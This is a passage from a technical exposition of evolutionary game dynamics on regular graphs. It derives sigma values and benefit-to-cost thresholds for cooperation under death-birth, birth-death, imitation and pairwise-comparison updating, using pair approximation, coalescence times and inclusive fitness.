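What happens at one border also settles which strategy has the higher fixation probability. As on the complete graph, ρ_C/ρ_D is a product with one factor for each number of cooperators, but on a long ring nearly all the factors are the same. For small w the ratio under DB is about

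1 + wN × (3R + S - T - 3P)/4.

The few factors for blocks of one or two players differ, which matters only on short rings.

### Clustering settles before the overall frequency moves

When each individual has three or more neighbours, cooperators can form clusters of too many shapes to track, instead of a single block with two ends. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore used pair approximation, a method taken from models of populations on lattices. It describes the population with two numbers, the share of cooperators, x, and the probability that a random neighbour of a cooperator is also a cooperator, q(C|C). The 

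calculation also needs q(C|D), the probability that a random neighbour of a defector is a cooperator, but this follows from the other two.

The approximation lies in one assumption: whether an individual's neighbour cooperates depends on that individual's own strategy and not on anyone further away.

Under weak selection, x changes much more slowly than clustering does. If w = 0, a cooperator replaces a defector as often as a defector replaces a cooperator, so x does not change on average. When w is small, the expected rate of change of x is of order w. Clustering develops even with w = 0, because offspring land beside their parents. If cooperators start out scattered at random, clusters begin to form at once. Clustering therefore reaches the level determined by the current x before x has changed much.

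To find that level under DB, count the links between pairs of cooperators.

- When a cooperator replaces a defector, one neighbour of the newcomer is its parent, who cooperates. Each of the other k - 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q(C|D). The population gains 1 + (k - 1) × q(C|D) such links on average.
- When a defector replaces a cooperator, the parent is a defector, and each of the other k - 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q(C|C). The population loses (k - 1) × q(C|C) such links on average.

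Both replacements are equally frequent at w = 0, so clustering is steady when the gain equals the loss, which means

q(C|C) - q(C|D) = 1/(k - 1).

A second equation comes from counting the links between cooperators and defectors from either end, which must give the same number:

x × [1 - q(C|C)] = (1 - x) × q(C|D).

Solving the two equations together gives

q(C|C) = 1/(k - 1) + x(k - 2)/(k - 1).

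When k = 4 and 10 per cent of the population cooperates, a neighbour of a cooperator cooperates with probability 0.4, and a neighbour of a defector with probability 0.067. The first term, 1/(k - 1), does not depend on x, so even very rare cooperators have k/(k - 1) cooperating neighbours on average, a little more than one. Nowak and colleagues use the term "invasion cluster" for the shape that such rare invaders settle into.

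The formula can also be interpreted in terms of ancestry. On a graph without loops, each step back along the ancestral line of either of two neighbours brings the lines closer together with probability 1/k and moves them further apart otherwise. Lines that are one step apart eventually meet with probability 1/(k - 1). If they meet, the two neighbours have inherited the same strategy; otherwise, the neighbour is a cooperator with probability x, like any other individual.

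### Counting a competitor's neighbours

We can now find sigma from a count at x = 1/2. This one value is enough because comparing ρ_C with ρ_D in a large population amounts to averaging the advantage that selection gives cooperators over all x from 0 to 1. To first order in w, this advantage is linear in x, so its average equals its value at x = 1/2.

At x = 1/2, the formula gives q(C|C) = k/[2(k - 1)]. Out of any k - 1 neighbours of a cooperator, an average of k/2 are cooperators and (k - 2)/2 are defectors.

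Under DB, the individuals competing for a vacancy have all just played against the one that died. At x = 1/2, cooperators who compete with defectors have lost a cooperating neighbour as often as a defecting one, which adds one half to each count. Such a cooperator therefore collected its payoff from (k + 1)/2 cooperators and (k - 1)/2 defectors on average. For a competing defector the numbers are reversed. Cooperators have the advantage when

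(k + 1)R + (k - 1)S > (k - 1)T + (k + 1)P,

so sigma = (k + 1)/(k - 1).

Under BD, the relevant comparison is between a cooperator and a neighbouring defector. Of the cooperator's other k - 1 neighbours, k/2 are cooperators and (k - 2)/2 are defectors. Including the neighbouring defector, the cooperator has k/2 neighbours of each type, so it meets both strategies equally often. The same is true of the defector. Cooperation is therefore favoured when R + S > T + P, which corresponds to sigma = 1.

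### The replicator equation on graphs

In a very large well-mixed population, random fluctuations average out and x follows the replicator equation,

dx/dt = x(1 - x) × (average payoff of cooperators - average payoff of defectors),

where the average payoffs are xR + (1 - x)S and xT + (1 - x)P. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, used pair approximation to find the corresponding equation for an infinite regular graph under weak selection. Apart from a constant factor that sets the speed, it is the same equation with a changed payoff matrix.

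| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator earns | R | S + m |
| a defector earns | T - m | P |

The graph and the update rule affect the outcome only through m:

- under DB, m = [(k + 1)R + S - T - (k + 1)P] / [(k + 1)(k - 2)];
- under BD, m = (R + S - T - P) / (k - 2).

Local competition adds m to one strategy's payoff and subtracts m from the other's, so m appears with opposite signs. R and P do not change, because individuals with the same strategy cannot displace each other's strategy. As k grows, m shrinks to zero and the equation approaches the ordinary replicator equation.

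The strategy that is risk-dominant in the changed game is the one that selection favours on the graph. The condition is R + S + m > T - m + P, or

R + S - T - P + 2m > 0.

For DB, inserting m and multiplying by (k + 1)(k - 2) gives

k(k + 1)(R - P) + k(k - 1)(S - T) > 0,

and division by k(k - 1) gives sigma = (k + 1)/(k - 1) again. For BD, the left-hand side becomes (R + S - T - P) × k/(k - 2). The graph multiplies the well-mixed condition by a positive number and leaves its sign alone, so sigma = 1 for every k.

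The changed matrix contains more information than sigma, including how the population moves. With k = 3 under DB, the prisoner's dilemma with R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1 has m = 2. The changed payoffs are 5, 2, 6 and 1, which is a snowdrift game, and cooperators and defectors coexist in equal numbers. Sigma is 2, so both sides of the sigma rule equal 10. Ohtsuki and Nowak's other example, with R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8, has m = 3. Its changed payoffs are 15, 3, 13 and 8, which is a stag hunt, and cooperators take over only if they start with more than 5/7 of the population. The donation game changes less, because cooperators under DB have the same advantage at every x, proportional to b - kc.

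BD changes the dynamics even though sigma stays at 1. Its m has the same sign as R + S - T - P, so it adds to the advantage of whichever strategy was already risk-dominant. In a snowdrift game where clearing the road is worth b to each driver and costs c, shared if both shovel, R + S - T - P equals b - 3c/2. BD therefore raises the share of cooperators if b/c > 3/2 and lowers it if b/c < 3/2. In a well-mixed population, that share is one half at b/c = 3/2 and rises with b/c, so BD makes the majority strategy more common. Ohtsuki and Nowak point out that this fits 2004 simulations by Hauert and Doebeli, in which spatial structure could reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game. The comparison is only qualitative, since those simulations did not use weak selection.

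### Imitation and pairwise comparison

The same method works for two rules that describe learning more naturally than birth and death do.

- Imitation: a random individual reconsiders its strategy. It keeps its own or copies that of a neighbour, and it chooses among itself and its k neighbours in proportion to fitness.
- Pairwise comparison: a random individual looks at one random neighbour and copies its strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(-w × D)), where D is the neighbour's payoff minus its own.

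Imitation differs from DB only in that the individual whose place is at stake takes part in the competition. Clustering settles at the same level under all four rules, but for imitation Ohtsuki and Nowak find

m = [(k + 3)R + 3S - 3T - (k + 3)P] / [(k + 3)(k - 2)].

Risk dominance in the changed game then gives sigma = (k + 3)/(k + 1). Counting neighbours explains this value. At x = 1/2, a defector with a cooperating neighbour also has k/2 defecting neighbours on average. When the defector updates, the cooperating neighbour competes with those k/2 defectors, as under DB, and with the defector itself, as under pairwise comparison. R and S count in the ratio k + 1 to k - 1 in the DB comparison and equally in the direct one. Adding these comparisons with weights k/2 and 1 gives the ratio k + 3 to k + 1.

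Pairwise comparison has the same m as BD, so sigma = 1. Both rules set a cooperator directly against a defector next to it.

| k | DB: (k + 1)/(k - 1) | Imitation: (k + 3)/(k + 1) | BD and pairwise comparison | (b/c)* under DB | (b/c)* under imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5/3 = 1.67 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3/2 = 1.50 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5/3 = 1.67 | 7/5 = 1.40 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 7/5 = 1.40 | 9/7 = 1.29 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
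| 10 | 11/9 = 1.22 | 13/11 = 1.18 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

Imitation with k neighbours has the same sigma as DB with k + 2 neighbours. Under DB, sigma exceeds 1 by 2/(k - 1), so cooperators lose most of the graph's benefit by the time each has ten neighbours.

Pair approximation does not justify the row for k = 2. On a ring, the formula for q(C|C) gives 1, which is right for solid blocks, but this makes the denominators of m zero. The border calculation, which we already used for DB and BD, justifies the row instead. For imitation it gives 5R + 3S > 3T + 5P, which agrees with the table, and for pairwise comparison it gives R + S > T + P.

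A stag hunt with k = 3, R = 2.6, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 2 shows how much the choice of update rule can matter. Mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff, but defection is risk-dominant.

| Population | m | Share above which cooperators spread | Favoured strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| well-mixed | 0 | 0.56 | defection |
| BD or pairwise comparison | -0.40 | 0.67 | defection |
| imitation | 0.10 | 0.53 | defection |
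| DB | 0.35 | 0.46 | cooperation |

With these values of S, T and P, the sigma rule reduces to R > 2 + 1/sigma. Cooperation therefore needs R above 2.5 under DB, above 2.67 under imitation and above 3 under BD.

### The 1/N test gives another inequality

Ohtsuki and colleagues also calculated the fixation probabilities themselves. They treated x as a quantity that drifts slowly under selection while chance makes it fluctuate, a method known as diffusion approximation, and found the probability that it reaches 1 before 0. If payoffs are totals over all k neighbours, the result for DB and large N is

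ρ_C/ρ_D = 1 + w × (N - 1)/2 × [(k + 1)R + (k - 1)S - (k - 1)T - (k + 1)P].

Tarnita and colleagues took their value of sigma for large regular graphs from the bracket, which is the sigma rule multiplied by k - 1.

Under DB, the test ρ_C > 1/N leads to a different condition, which the opening section gave for k = 4:

(k + 1)²R + (2k² - 2k - 1)S > (k² - k + 1)T + (2k² + k - 1)P.

With one more step, the changed matrix gives this result too. The descendants of a lone cooperator must first get through a long stretch in which they are rare, so payoffs at low x count for more. In the calculation, the advantage at each x carries a weight proportional to 1 - x. Averaging a straight line with these weights gives its value at x = 1/3. The test therefore asks whether cooperators do better than defectors in the changed game when they make up a third of the population:

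R + 2(S + m) > (T - m) + 2P.

Inserting m for DB and multiplying by (k + 1)(k - 2) gives the long inequality above. As k grows, m goes to zero and the condition becomes R + 2S > T + 2P, already known as the one-third rule for well-mixed populations. Comparing ρ_C with ρ_D uses the midpoint because the descendants of a lone defector have the opposite weights, proportional to x, and the two sets of weights have the same sum at every x.

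For BD, the same substitution turns the 1/N test into

(k + 1)R + (2k - 1)S > (k + 1)T + (2k - 1)P,

which depends on k although sigma does not.

If R is left open in the stag hunt from the last table, the 1/N test under DB requires R > 2.94, while the sigma rule requires R > 2.5. In the donation game, the cooperators' advantage is the same at every x, including 1/3 and 1/2, so both tests give b/c > k.

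### What pair approximation ignores

The assumption behind pair approximation holds on an infinite tree, where each individual has k neighbours and no path leads back to its starting point. Real graphs have loops, including triangles, in which two neighbours of the same individual are also neighbours of each other. Their strategies therefore tend to match more often than the method assumes. Pair approximation does not distinguish between a triangular lattice, which has many triangles, and a random graph with the same degree, k = 6.

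Random regular graphs come closest to the ideal, because their loops get longer as N grows and each neighbourhood looks like part of a tree. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) extended the DB calculation to games with more than two players and compared it with simulations. The calculation agreed with the simulations on random regular graphs and rings but differed systematically on other graphs. Wang and colleagues show that in public goods games, where a whole neighbourhood plays together, the exact conditions for cooperation contain a term that pair approximation omits, the clustering coefficient, which measures how common triangles are.

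The method also requires N to be much larger than k. It fails on the complete graph, where k = N - 1. The formula (k + 1)/(k - 1) then gives N/(N - 2), which is above 1, but the correct value is the reciprocal, (N - 2)/N. An exact treatment of finite regular graphs corrects the formula.

### Durrett's theorem for infinite lattices

The large-graph values have been proved correct for one family of graphs with many loops. Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, studied games on infinite lattices of three or more dimensions. Each individual interacts with the one at displacement z with probability p(z), which can differ between neighbours, and the same probabilities determine where offspring go. p(z) must equal p(-z), be zero beyond some finite distance, and have the same spread in every direction.

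Unequal weights make the number of neighbours ambiguous, so Durrett replaces k by an effective number of neighbours,

κ = 1 / (sum over all z of p(z) × p(-z)).

The sum is the probability that two random steps lead back to the start. With k equally likely neighbours, that probability is 1/k and κ = k, so the simple cubic lattice has κ = 6. Suppose instead that an individual has 18 neighbours, the six nearest and the twelve diagonal ones, and meets each nearest neighbour three times as often as each diagonal one. Then κ is about 13.6.

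Durrett proves that for small w the sigma rule holds with

- sigma = 1 under BD;
- sigma = (κ + 1)/(κ - 1) under DB.

This model has no mutation, and "favoured" means having a long-run share above one half. Because N is infinite, Durrett calls selection "small" and reserves "weak" for w of order 1/N. The proof rescales space and time so that, in the limit, the local share of cooperators, u, follows an equation with a diffusion term and a reaction term. The reaction term comes from the replicator equation for a modified game of the kind Ohtsuki and Nowak had found. Cooperators end up with a share above one half exactly when this term is positive at u = 1/2.

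The value for DB follows from three individuals. Choose two neighbours of a vacancy independently of each other and call them the candidate and the rival. Then choose one of the candidate's neighbours as its partner in the game. The candidate's payoff improves its chance of filling the vacancy at the rival's expense, which affects the number of cooperators only if candidate and rival have different strategies. If they do, there are two possibilities:

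- The partner matches the candidate, so the rival is the odd one out. The candidate earns R or P.
- The partner matches the rival, so the candidate is the odd one out. The candidate earns S or T.

At u = 1/2 both strategies are equally likely in each role. The weight on R and P is therefore proportional to the probability that the rival is the odd one out, and the weight on S and T is proportional to the probability that the candidate is the odd one out. Sigma is the first probability divided by the second.

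Let d1, d2 and d3 be the probabilities that two individuals one, two or three random steps apart have different strategies. The candidate is one step from its partner and two steps from the rival, by way of the vacancy. The rival is three steps from the partner. Two of the three can differ only if one of them is the odd one out, so

- d1 = P(candidate odd) + P(partner odd);
- d2 = P(candidate odd) + P(rival odd);
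- d3 = P(rival odd) + P(partner odd).

Solving for the two probabilities that we need gives

sigma = (d2 + d3 - d1) / (d1 + d2 - d3).

Durrett derives the relations between these quantities from ancestral lines. Two individuals can have different strategies only if their lines, followed backwards as random walks, never meet. Lines that start one step apart have not yet met, so their chance of never meeting is on average the same after the next step, when they are two random steps apart. This gives d2 = d1.

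A third step brings in something new. With probability 1/κ the first two steps cancel out, and the "two" individuals are one and the same. Such a pair adds nothing to d2, but a third step turns it into a pair of neighbours, who differ with probability d1. For all other pairs the third step makes no difference on average. So

d3 = d1 × (1 + 1/κ).

Inserting both relations gives

sigma = (1 + 1/κ) / (1 - 1/κ) = (κ + 1)/(κ - 1).

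Under BD, the parent corresponds to the candidate and the individual it replaces corresponds to the rival. They are one step apart, and the replaced individual is two steps from the parent's partner. The ratio becomes d2/(2 × d1 - d2), which is 1 because d2 = d1.

The probability d1 cancels out in both cases. It depends on all the loops in the lattice, which pair approximation doesn't handle correctly. Under BD the changed game has m = λ × (R + S - T - P), where λ depends on how likely three ancestral lines are to meet. Durrett reports simulations in which λ is about 0.5 on the simple cubic lattice, while pair approximation with k = 6 gives 1/(k - 2) = 0.25. Pair approximation therefore underestimates the size of m by a factor of about two, but it still gives the exact value of sigma because sigma = 1 for any positive λ.

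In a well-mixed stag hunt, the winner depends on the starting share. Durrett shows that on these lattices, the strategy that the sigma rule favours takes over every finite region if the changed game is still a stag hunt, w is small enough, and both strategies start out common enough everywhere. If the changed game is a snowdrift game, cooperators and defectors coexist, with shares close to that game's equilibrium.

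The proof does not extend to the square grid. In one or two dimensions, two random walks always meet eventually, so without selection any two individuals end up with the same strategy. This leaves no lasting local mixture of cooperators and defectors from which to calculate the effect of a small w.

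## Exact values on finite regular graphs

The values of sigma in the previous section, (k + 1)/(k - 1) under DB and 1 under BD, hold only in very large populations. For a regular graph of any size, we can calculate sigma exactly by tracing the ancestry of pairs of individuals. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* develops this method for all graphs, and on regular graphs the equations are simple enough to solve by hand.

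### Two ancestral lines

Under weak selection, we only need to know how the strategies are arranged when w = 0. In that case, a newborn's parent lived in a random place next to the newborn's, its grandparent in a random place next to the parent's, and so on. An ancestral line traced backwards is therefore a random walk that moves to each of the k neighbouring places with probability 1/k.

If two lines meet, they have reached a common ancestor and continue as one. Without mutation, both individuals have inherited that ancestor's strategy. If the lines reach the initial population without meeting, the two individuals descend from different founders, whose strategies may differ.

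We count the time until two lines meet in ticks. At each tick, one of the two lines, with equal chances, moves one step. For two different places,

coalescence time = 1 + average coalescence time after one such move.

Two lines in the same place have already met, so their coalescence time is 0. Each pair of places has one equation, and together the equations determine all the coalescence times. On a ring of N players, the lines move one place closer together or further apart at each tick, and the solution for two players d places apart is d × (N - d). On a ring of six, the times are 5 for neighbours, 8 for players two places apart and 9 for players on opposite sides.

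Coalescence times also measure how long two places hold different strategies. Suppose that one mutant appears in a random place and the population drifts until only one strategy is left. At any later moment, two individuals differ only if their lines have not met since the mutant appeared and one of the lines leads back to the mutant. Lines that have not met lead to two different founders, one of which is the mutant with probability 2/N. The two places therefore differ for an expected number of update steps equal to 2/N times the expected number until the lines meet. One tick corresponds to N/2 update steps on average, because only two in every N steps replace one of the two individuals. The factors cancel, so the expected number of steps spent with different strategies equals the coalescence time in ticks.

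### The condition under DB

Let t_n be the expected coalescence time for the two ends of an n-step random walk that starts at a random vertex. Then t_1 is the average for neighbours. A longer walk can end where it began, for instance when the second step reverses the first, and such walks count as zero in the average.

Without selection, an individual on a regular graph fills an average of one neighbouring vacancy for each time it dies. Under DB, a small w changes this number in proportion to the individual's payoff minus the average payoff of the candidates for the vacancies next to it. A two-step random walk from the individual ends at such a candidate, going first to the vacancy and then to one of its neighbours. The walk may return to the individual itself, which is also a candidate.

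Cooperators therefore gain if, over the whole history of the mutant's descendants, a cooperator earns more on average than a rival two steps away. In the donation game this condition is

-c × t2 + b × (t3 - t1) > 0.

Each term compares the cooperator with its rival:

- **-c × t2** is the cost that the cooperator pays and the rival avoids. The two differ in this respect only while the rival defects.
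- **b × t3** is the benefit that the rival misses while its partner in the game defects. That partner is one step from the rival and three steps from the cooperator.
- **-b × t1** is the benefit that the cooperator misses while its own partner, one step away, defects.

These times are half of t2, t3 and t1, because a coalescence time also includes the periods when the roles of the two places are reversed. This common factor of one half does not affect the sign.

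If t3 is larger than t1, the critical ratio is t2/(t3 - t1). Converting it into sigma gives

sigma = (t2 + t3 - t1) / (t1 + t2 - t3),

which is Durrett's formula for infinite lattices with coalescence times in place of the probabilities d1, d2 and d3.

### Where the return probability enters

On a regular graph, we don't need to solve for every pair of places, because each t_n follows from the one before. If the two ends of an n-step walk are different places, one tick passes and one end moves a random step, so they become the ends of a walk with n + 1 steps. If the ends were always different, t_n would equal 1 + t_(n+1).

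But with some probability p_n the walk ends where it began. The coalescence time is then 0, whereas the expression 1 + t_(n+1) treats the two lines as if they separated and had to meet again. Let M be the expected number of ticks this would take, including the one that separates them. Subtracting it for the walks that return gives t_n = 1 + t_(n+1) - p_n × M, or

t_(n+1) = t_n - 1 + p_n × M.

Very long walks determine M. After enough steps, the walk is equally likely to be anywhere, so p_n is 1/N and another step no longer changes t_n. The recursion becomes 0 = -1 + M/N, and M = N. (On some graphs, such as rings with an even number of players, p_n alternates between 0 and 2/N, but its average is still 1/N.)

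On graphs with little symmetry, M may vary from place to place, and this argument gives only its average. The average is enough, because p_0, p_1 and p_2 are the same at every place on a regular graph. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, use this average to obtain the three times we need:

- A walk of no steps is always at its starting point, so p_0 = 1 and **t1 = N - 1**.
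- One step always leads somewhere else, so p_1 = 0 and **t2 = N - 2**.
- A second step undoes the first with probability 1/k, so p_2 = 1/k and **t3 = N + N/k - 3**.

The number of neighbours appears only in t3. No other feature of the graph matters, so loops and triangles, which pair approximation ignores, have no effect on sigma here.

On a ring of six nodes, the coalescence time is 5 for neighbours, 8 for nodes two places apart and 9 for nodes three places apart. A one-step walk always ends at a neighbour, so t1 = 5. A two-step walk returns to its start half the time and otherwise ends two places away, so t2 = 8/2 = 4. A three-step walk ends one place away with probability 3/4 and three places away with probability 1/4, so t3 = 15/4 + 9/4 = 6. The formulas give the same three values for N = 6 and k = 2.

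Allen and Nowak derive a similar recursion from a model with mutation, for graphs on which every place is equivalent. They call two individuals identical by descent if no mutation has occurred in either lineage since their common ancestor. Each tick corresponds to one replacement, which carries a mutation with probability u. For small u, the two ends of an n-step walk are therefore identical by descent with probability 1 - u × t_n. Allen and Nowak find that adding a step to the walk lowers this probability by u × (N × p_n - 1), which gives the recursion above with M = N. This connects the calculation to the original definition of "favoured", which is based on the long-run share of cooperators under mutation.

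### Sigma for N players with k neighbours each

Inserting the three times into the condition for DB gives

b × (N/k - 2) > c × (N - 2).

When N/k is larger than 2, the critical ratio is

(b/c)* = (N - 2)/(N/k - 2),

and the conversion formula gives

sigma = [(k + 1)N - 4k] / [(k - 1)N].

This formula reproduces the values found earlier by other methods. For a ring, k = 2 and sigma is (3N - 8)/N, which approaches 3 as the ring grows. For the complete graph, k = N - 1 and the numerator becomes (N - 2)², so sigma is (N - 2)/N. As N grows with k fixed, the term 4k becomes negligible and sigma approaches (k + 1)/(k - 1).

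The table shows how sigma changes with population size when everybody has four neighbours.

| N | t1 | t2 | t3 | sigma | (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (complete graph) | 4 | 3 | 3.25 | 0.60 | -4 |
| 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 | none |
| 9 | 8 | 7 | 8.25 | 1.07 | 28 |
| 20 | 19 | 18 | 22 | 1.40 | 6 |
| 100 | 99 | 98 | 122 | 1.61 | 4.26 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 998 | 1,247 | 1.66 | 4.02 |

With 100 players and four neighbours each, the rule b/c > k is a good approximation, since the exact threshold is 4.26 instead of 4. With 20 players the threshold is 6, which is 50% above the rule's value. Other games also have a minimum population size. The stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2 needs sigma above 1.5, which requires more than 32 players when each has four neighbours.

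### Why N must exceed 2k

Sigma is above 1 when (k + 1)N - 4k > (k - 1)N, which simplifies to N > 2k. If each individual is connected to half the population or more, weak selection never favours cooperation in the donation game, however large the benefit. When N = 2k, sigma is 1 and the sigma rule reduces to risk dominance. When N < 2k, sigma is below 1 and spite can succeed.

One graph with N = 2k shows why the benefit stops helping. It has two groups of k individuals, and each individual is connected to every member of the other group. One-step and three-step walks both end at a random member of the other group. The cooperator's partner and the rival's partner are therefore equally likely to cooperate, so t3 equals t1 and b drops out of the condition, leaving only the cost. The recursion gives the same result for other regular graphs with N = 2k, although their walks are less simple.

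These values apply when mutation is rare. For a graph with six players and k = 3, the formula gives sigma = 1, while Tarnita and colleagues found about 0.94 in simulations with a mutation rate of 0.1.

### The same calculation for BD

On a regular graph, BD and DB are the same process when w = 0, so t1, t2 and t3 do not change. What changes is the comparison. An individual now reproduces in proportion to its own fitness, and it dies when a neighbour's offspring lands on it, which happens more often if its neighbours have high fitness. To first order in w, its expected gain is proportional to its own payoff minus the average payoff of its neighbours. The rival is therefore one step away, and the rival's partner is two steps away. The condition becomes

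-c × t1 + b × (t2 - t1) > 0.

With t1 = N - 1 and t2 = N - 2, this is

-c × (N - 1) - b > 0,

which is impossible for positive b and c. The benefit even counts slightly against the cooperator. The critical ratio is -(N - 1), and

sigma = (N - 2)/N

for every k. The number of neighbours has no influence because the condition does not contain t3, the only one of the three times that depends on k. A ring of 100 players and a complete graph of 100 players both have sigma = 0.98 under BD, whereas under DB the ring has 2.92.

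Tarnita and colleagues knew that the ring and the complete graph share this value and conjectured that all regular graphs do. Allen and colleagues' calculation confirms the conjecture. It also gives the correct critical ratio, which the 2009 paper misprints as -1/(N - 1).

### Earlier routes to the same numbers

In *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (2007), Taylor, Day and Wild derived the formulas for both conditions before the coalescence method was developed. They used inclusive fitness, which adds up an action's effects on everybody's reproduction and weights each effect by relatedness to the actor. Their derivation requires a symmetric graph, in which any two places can be exchanged, with other players moved if necessary, without changing the pattern of links. Rings and complete graphs meet this requirement.

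Taylor and colleagues use two graphs with k = 3 to show the effect of population size. Each consists of two rings of equal size, with every player joined to one player in the other ring. The ratio b/c must exceed 3.4 when each ring has 18 players, and 6 when each has five. The researchers also simulated DB for symmetric graphs with k = 3 and between 6 and 20 players. They set c = 0.1 and ran the process 10,000 times for each combination of N and b/c. The formula correctly predicted whether a lone cooperator would do better or worse than a neutral mutant, even though selection was not extremely weak.

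Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter published the same critical ratio for DB in 2007. Tarnita and colleagues credited both groups and converted the result into sigma. Ohtsuki and Nowak had already found exact fixation probabilities for the ring in 2006.

Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, proved the condition for DB on every connected regular graph, so the symmetry requirement is unnecessary. The earlier proof did not cover the Frucht graph, for example, which has 12 vertices with three neighbours each and no symmetry. Its critical ratio is 5, as for any other connected regular graph with N = 12 and k = 3.

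Chen's theorem also allows any number of initial cooperators, n, if their places are random. With average payoffs, their probability of taking over the population is

n/N + w × n(N - n)/[2N(N - 1)] × [b(N/k - 2) - c(N - 2)] + terms of order w².

The last bracket determines the sign and does not contain n, so the critical ratio is the same for one randomly placed cooperator as for fifty. The size of the effect does depend on n. With N = 100, k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.01, the bracket is 17. To first order, selection raises the chance that cooperators take over from 1 per cent to 1.085 per cent when there is one at the start, and from 50 per cent to 52.1 per cent when there are fifty.

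The same paper covers imitation, in which the individual that updates may keep its own strategy. Rearranging Chen's condition gives

sigma = [(k + 3)N - 4(k + 1)] / [(k + 1)N].

Sigma approaches (k + 3)/(k + 1) as N grows and equals (N - 2)/N on the complete graph. Cooperation requires N > 2k + 2, a slightly stricter bound than under DB. With k = 4 and N = 100, sigma is 1.36 and the critical ratio is 6.56.

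### When several cooperators start in chosen places

Averaging over random placements hides much of the variation in sigma between starting arrangements. In *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) calculate sigma for each arrangement separately. They compare the chance that cooperators take over from a given arrangement with the chance that defectors take over from the same arrangement with the strategies exchanged. For one initial mutant, this is the usual comparison of ρ_C with ρ_D. Only this case determines which strategy is more abundant under rare mutation, because mutants then arrive one at a time. Arrangements with several cooperators matter if the cooperators migrate into a population together or someone places them there.

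The result depends on three probabilities in the starting arrangement:

- h, that two individuals drawn at random have different strategies, where the same individual may be drawn twice;
- h1, that a random individual and a random neighbour have different strategies;
- h2, that the two ends of a two-step random walk have different strategies.

In these terms, the formula for DB is

sigma = [(k + 1)N × h - 2k × h1 - k × h2] / [(k - 1)N × h + k × h2],

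and for BD it is

sigma = (N × h - h1) / (N × h + h1).

A single mutant gives the same h, h1 and h2 at any vertex, and the formulas then reduce to the ones derived above. With several cooperators, DB favours arrangements in which neighbours and two-step neighbours tend to match. The table shows the results of both formulas for the ring of six.

| Cooperators stand at | sigma under DB | (b/c)* under DB | sigma under BD |
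|---|---|---|---|
| any one place | 1.67 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.80 | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.67 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.40 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.91 | 3.2 | 0.80 |

Under DB, adding a second cooperator next to the first lowers the critical ratio from 4 to 3.5, but adding one on the opposite side raises it to 6. In the opening section's example, with b = 5 and c = 1, weak selection therefore helps a lone cooperator and hurts two cooperators who start on opposite sides. The pair still has a better chance of taking over than a lone cooperator, but a lower one than the 2/6 it would have under neutral drift.

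Chen and colleagues prove that placing a second cooperator next to the first lowers the critical ratio on every regular graph with N > 2k. Each cooperator added at least three steps from the others raises the ratio.

Near the bound N = 2k, the starting arrangement can determine whether cooperation can be favoured at all. Consider a ring of eight players, each also joined to the players two places away, so that k = 4. A lone cooperator has sigma = 1, so no benefit is large enough, while two neighbouring cooperators have a critical b/c of 42. Chen and colleagues show the reverse on a graph with nine players and k = 4, where a lone cooperator needs b/c above 28 but a certain arrangement of several cooperators cannot be favoured at any ratio.

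These differences disappear in large populations. For fixed k, the terms with N × h dominate the formula for DB as N grows, and the critical ratio approaches k from every starting arrangement. With 10,000 players and four neighbours each, a bound from Chen and colleagues puts the critical ratio within 0.4 of 4 wherever the cooperators start. Under BD, sigma is below 1 for every arrangement that contains both strategies, so no placement of cooperators offsets the effect of the update rule.

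## Why the update rule changes sigma

### Who loses when a neighbour does better

BD and DB produce the same clusters on a regular graph when there is no selection, so the difference in sigma must come from how payoffs act once selection is introduced. Individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring. Because the population size is fixed, each extra offspring takes someone else's place, and the update rule determines who is replaced.

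Suppose a cooperator helps one of its neighbours.

- Under BD, the recipient reproduces more often, and each extra offspring replaces one of the recipient's own neighbours. With probability 1/k that neighbour is the helper. Otherwise it is somebody else close to the helper, and quite likely a fellow cooperator.
- Under DB, the recipient wins more of the vacancies next to it. The losers are the other neighbours of those vacancies. They live two random steps from the recipient and three from the helper, so they are less likely to belong to the helper's cluster.

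On the long ring, for example, the two players at the border each have one cooperating neighbour, so b cancels when they compete under BD. Under DB, the border cooperator competes with the second defector, which has no cooperating neighbour, so the cooperator has the advantage if b > 2c.

*Cellular cooperation with shift updating and repulsion* (Pavlogiannis, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) explains the condition b > kc for larger k in the same way. Under DB, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than its rival, and the benefit from that neighbour must cover the cost of helping all k neighbours.

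Allen and colleagues say the problem with BD is that helping a neighbour makes that neighbour more likely to replace the helper. Cooperators gain from clustering because they receive more help, but they lose as much by competing with others who receive it.

### Relatives helped and relatives displaced

Biologists know this cancellation from inclusive fitness theory, which W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. In 1992 Peter Taylor analysed a population divided into patches, where some offspring stay and the rest disperse. Less dispersal makes the members of a patch more closely related, which should favour altruism, but it also makes them compete more with each other. In Taylor's model the two effects cancelled exactly, so the condition for altruism to evolve did not depend on the dispersal rate.

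The same bookkeeping works on regular graphs. Let r_n be the average relatedness between the two ends of an n-step random walk. Relatedness is 1 to oneself and averages 0 over the whole population, so it can be negative. In terms of coalescence times,

r_n = 1 - t_n / (average coalescence time of two random individuals),

where the same individual may be drawn twice. Cooperation spreads under BD when

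b × (r1 - r2) - c × (1 - r1) > 0,

and under DB when

b × (r1 - r3) - c × (1 - r2) > 0.

The first bracket in each line compares the neighbour who receives the help with the individuals who lose their places because of that help. The second bracket compares the helper, who has fewer offspring because of the cost, with the individuals those missing offspring would have displaced.

On the ring of six from the earlier sections, the average coalescence time of two random individuals is 35/6, and the terms are as follows.

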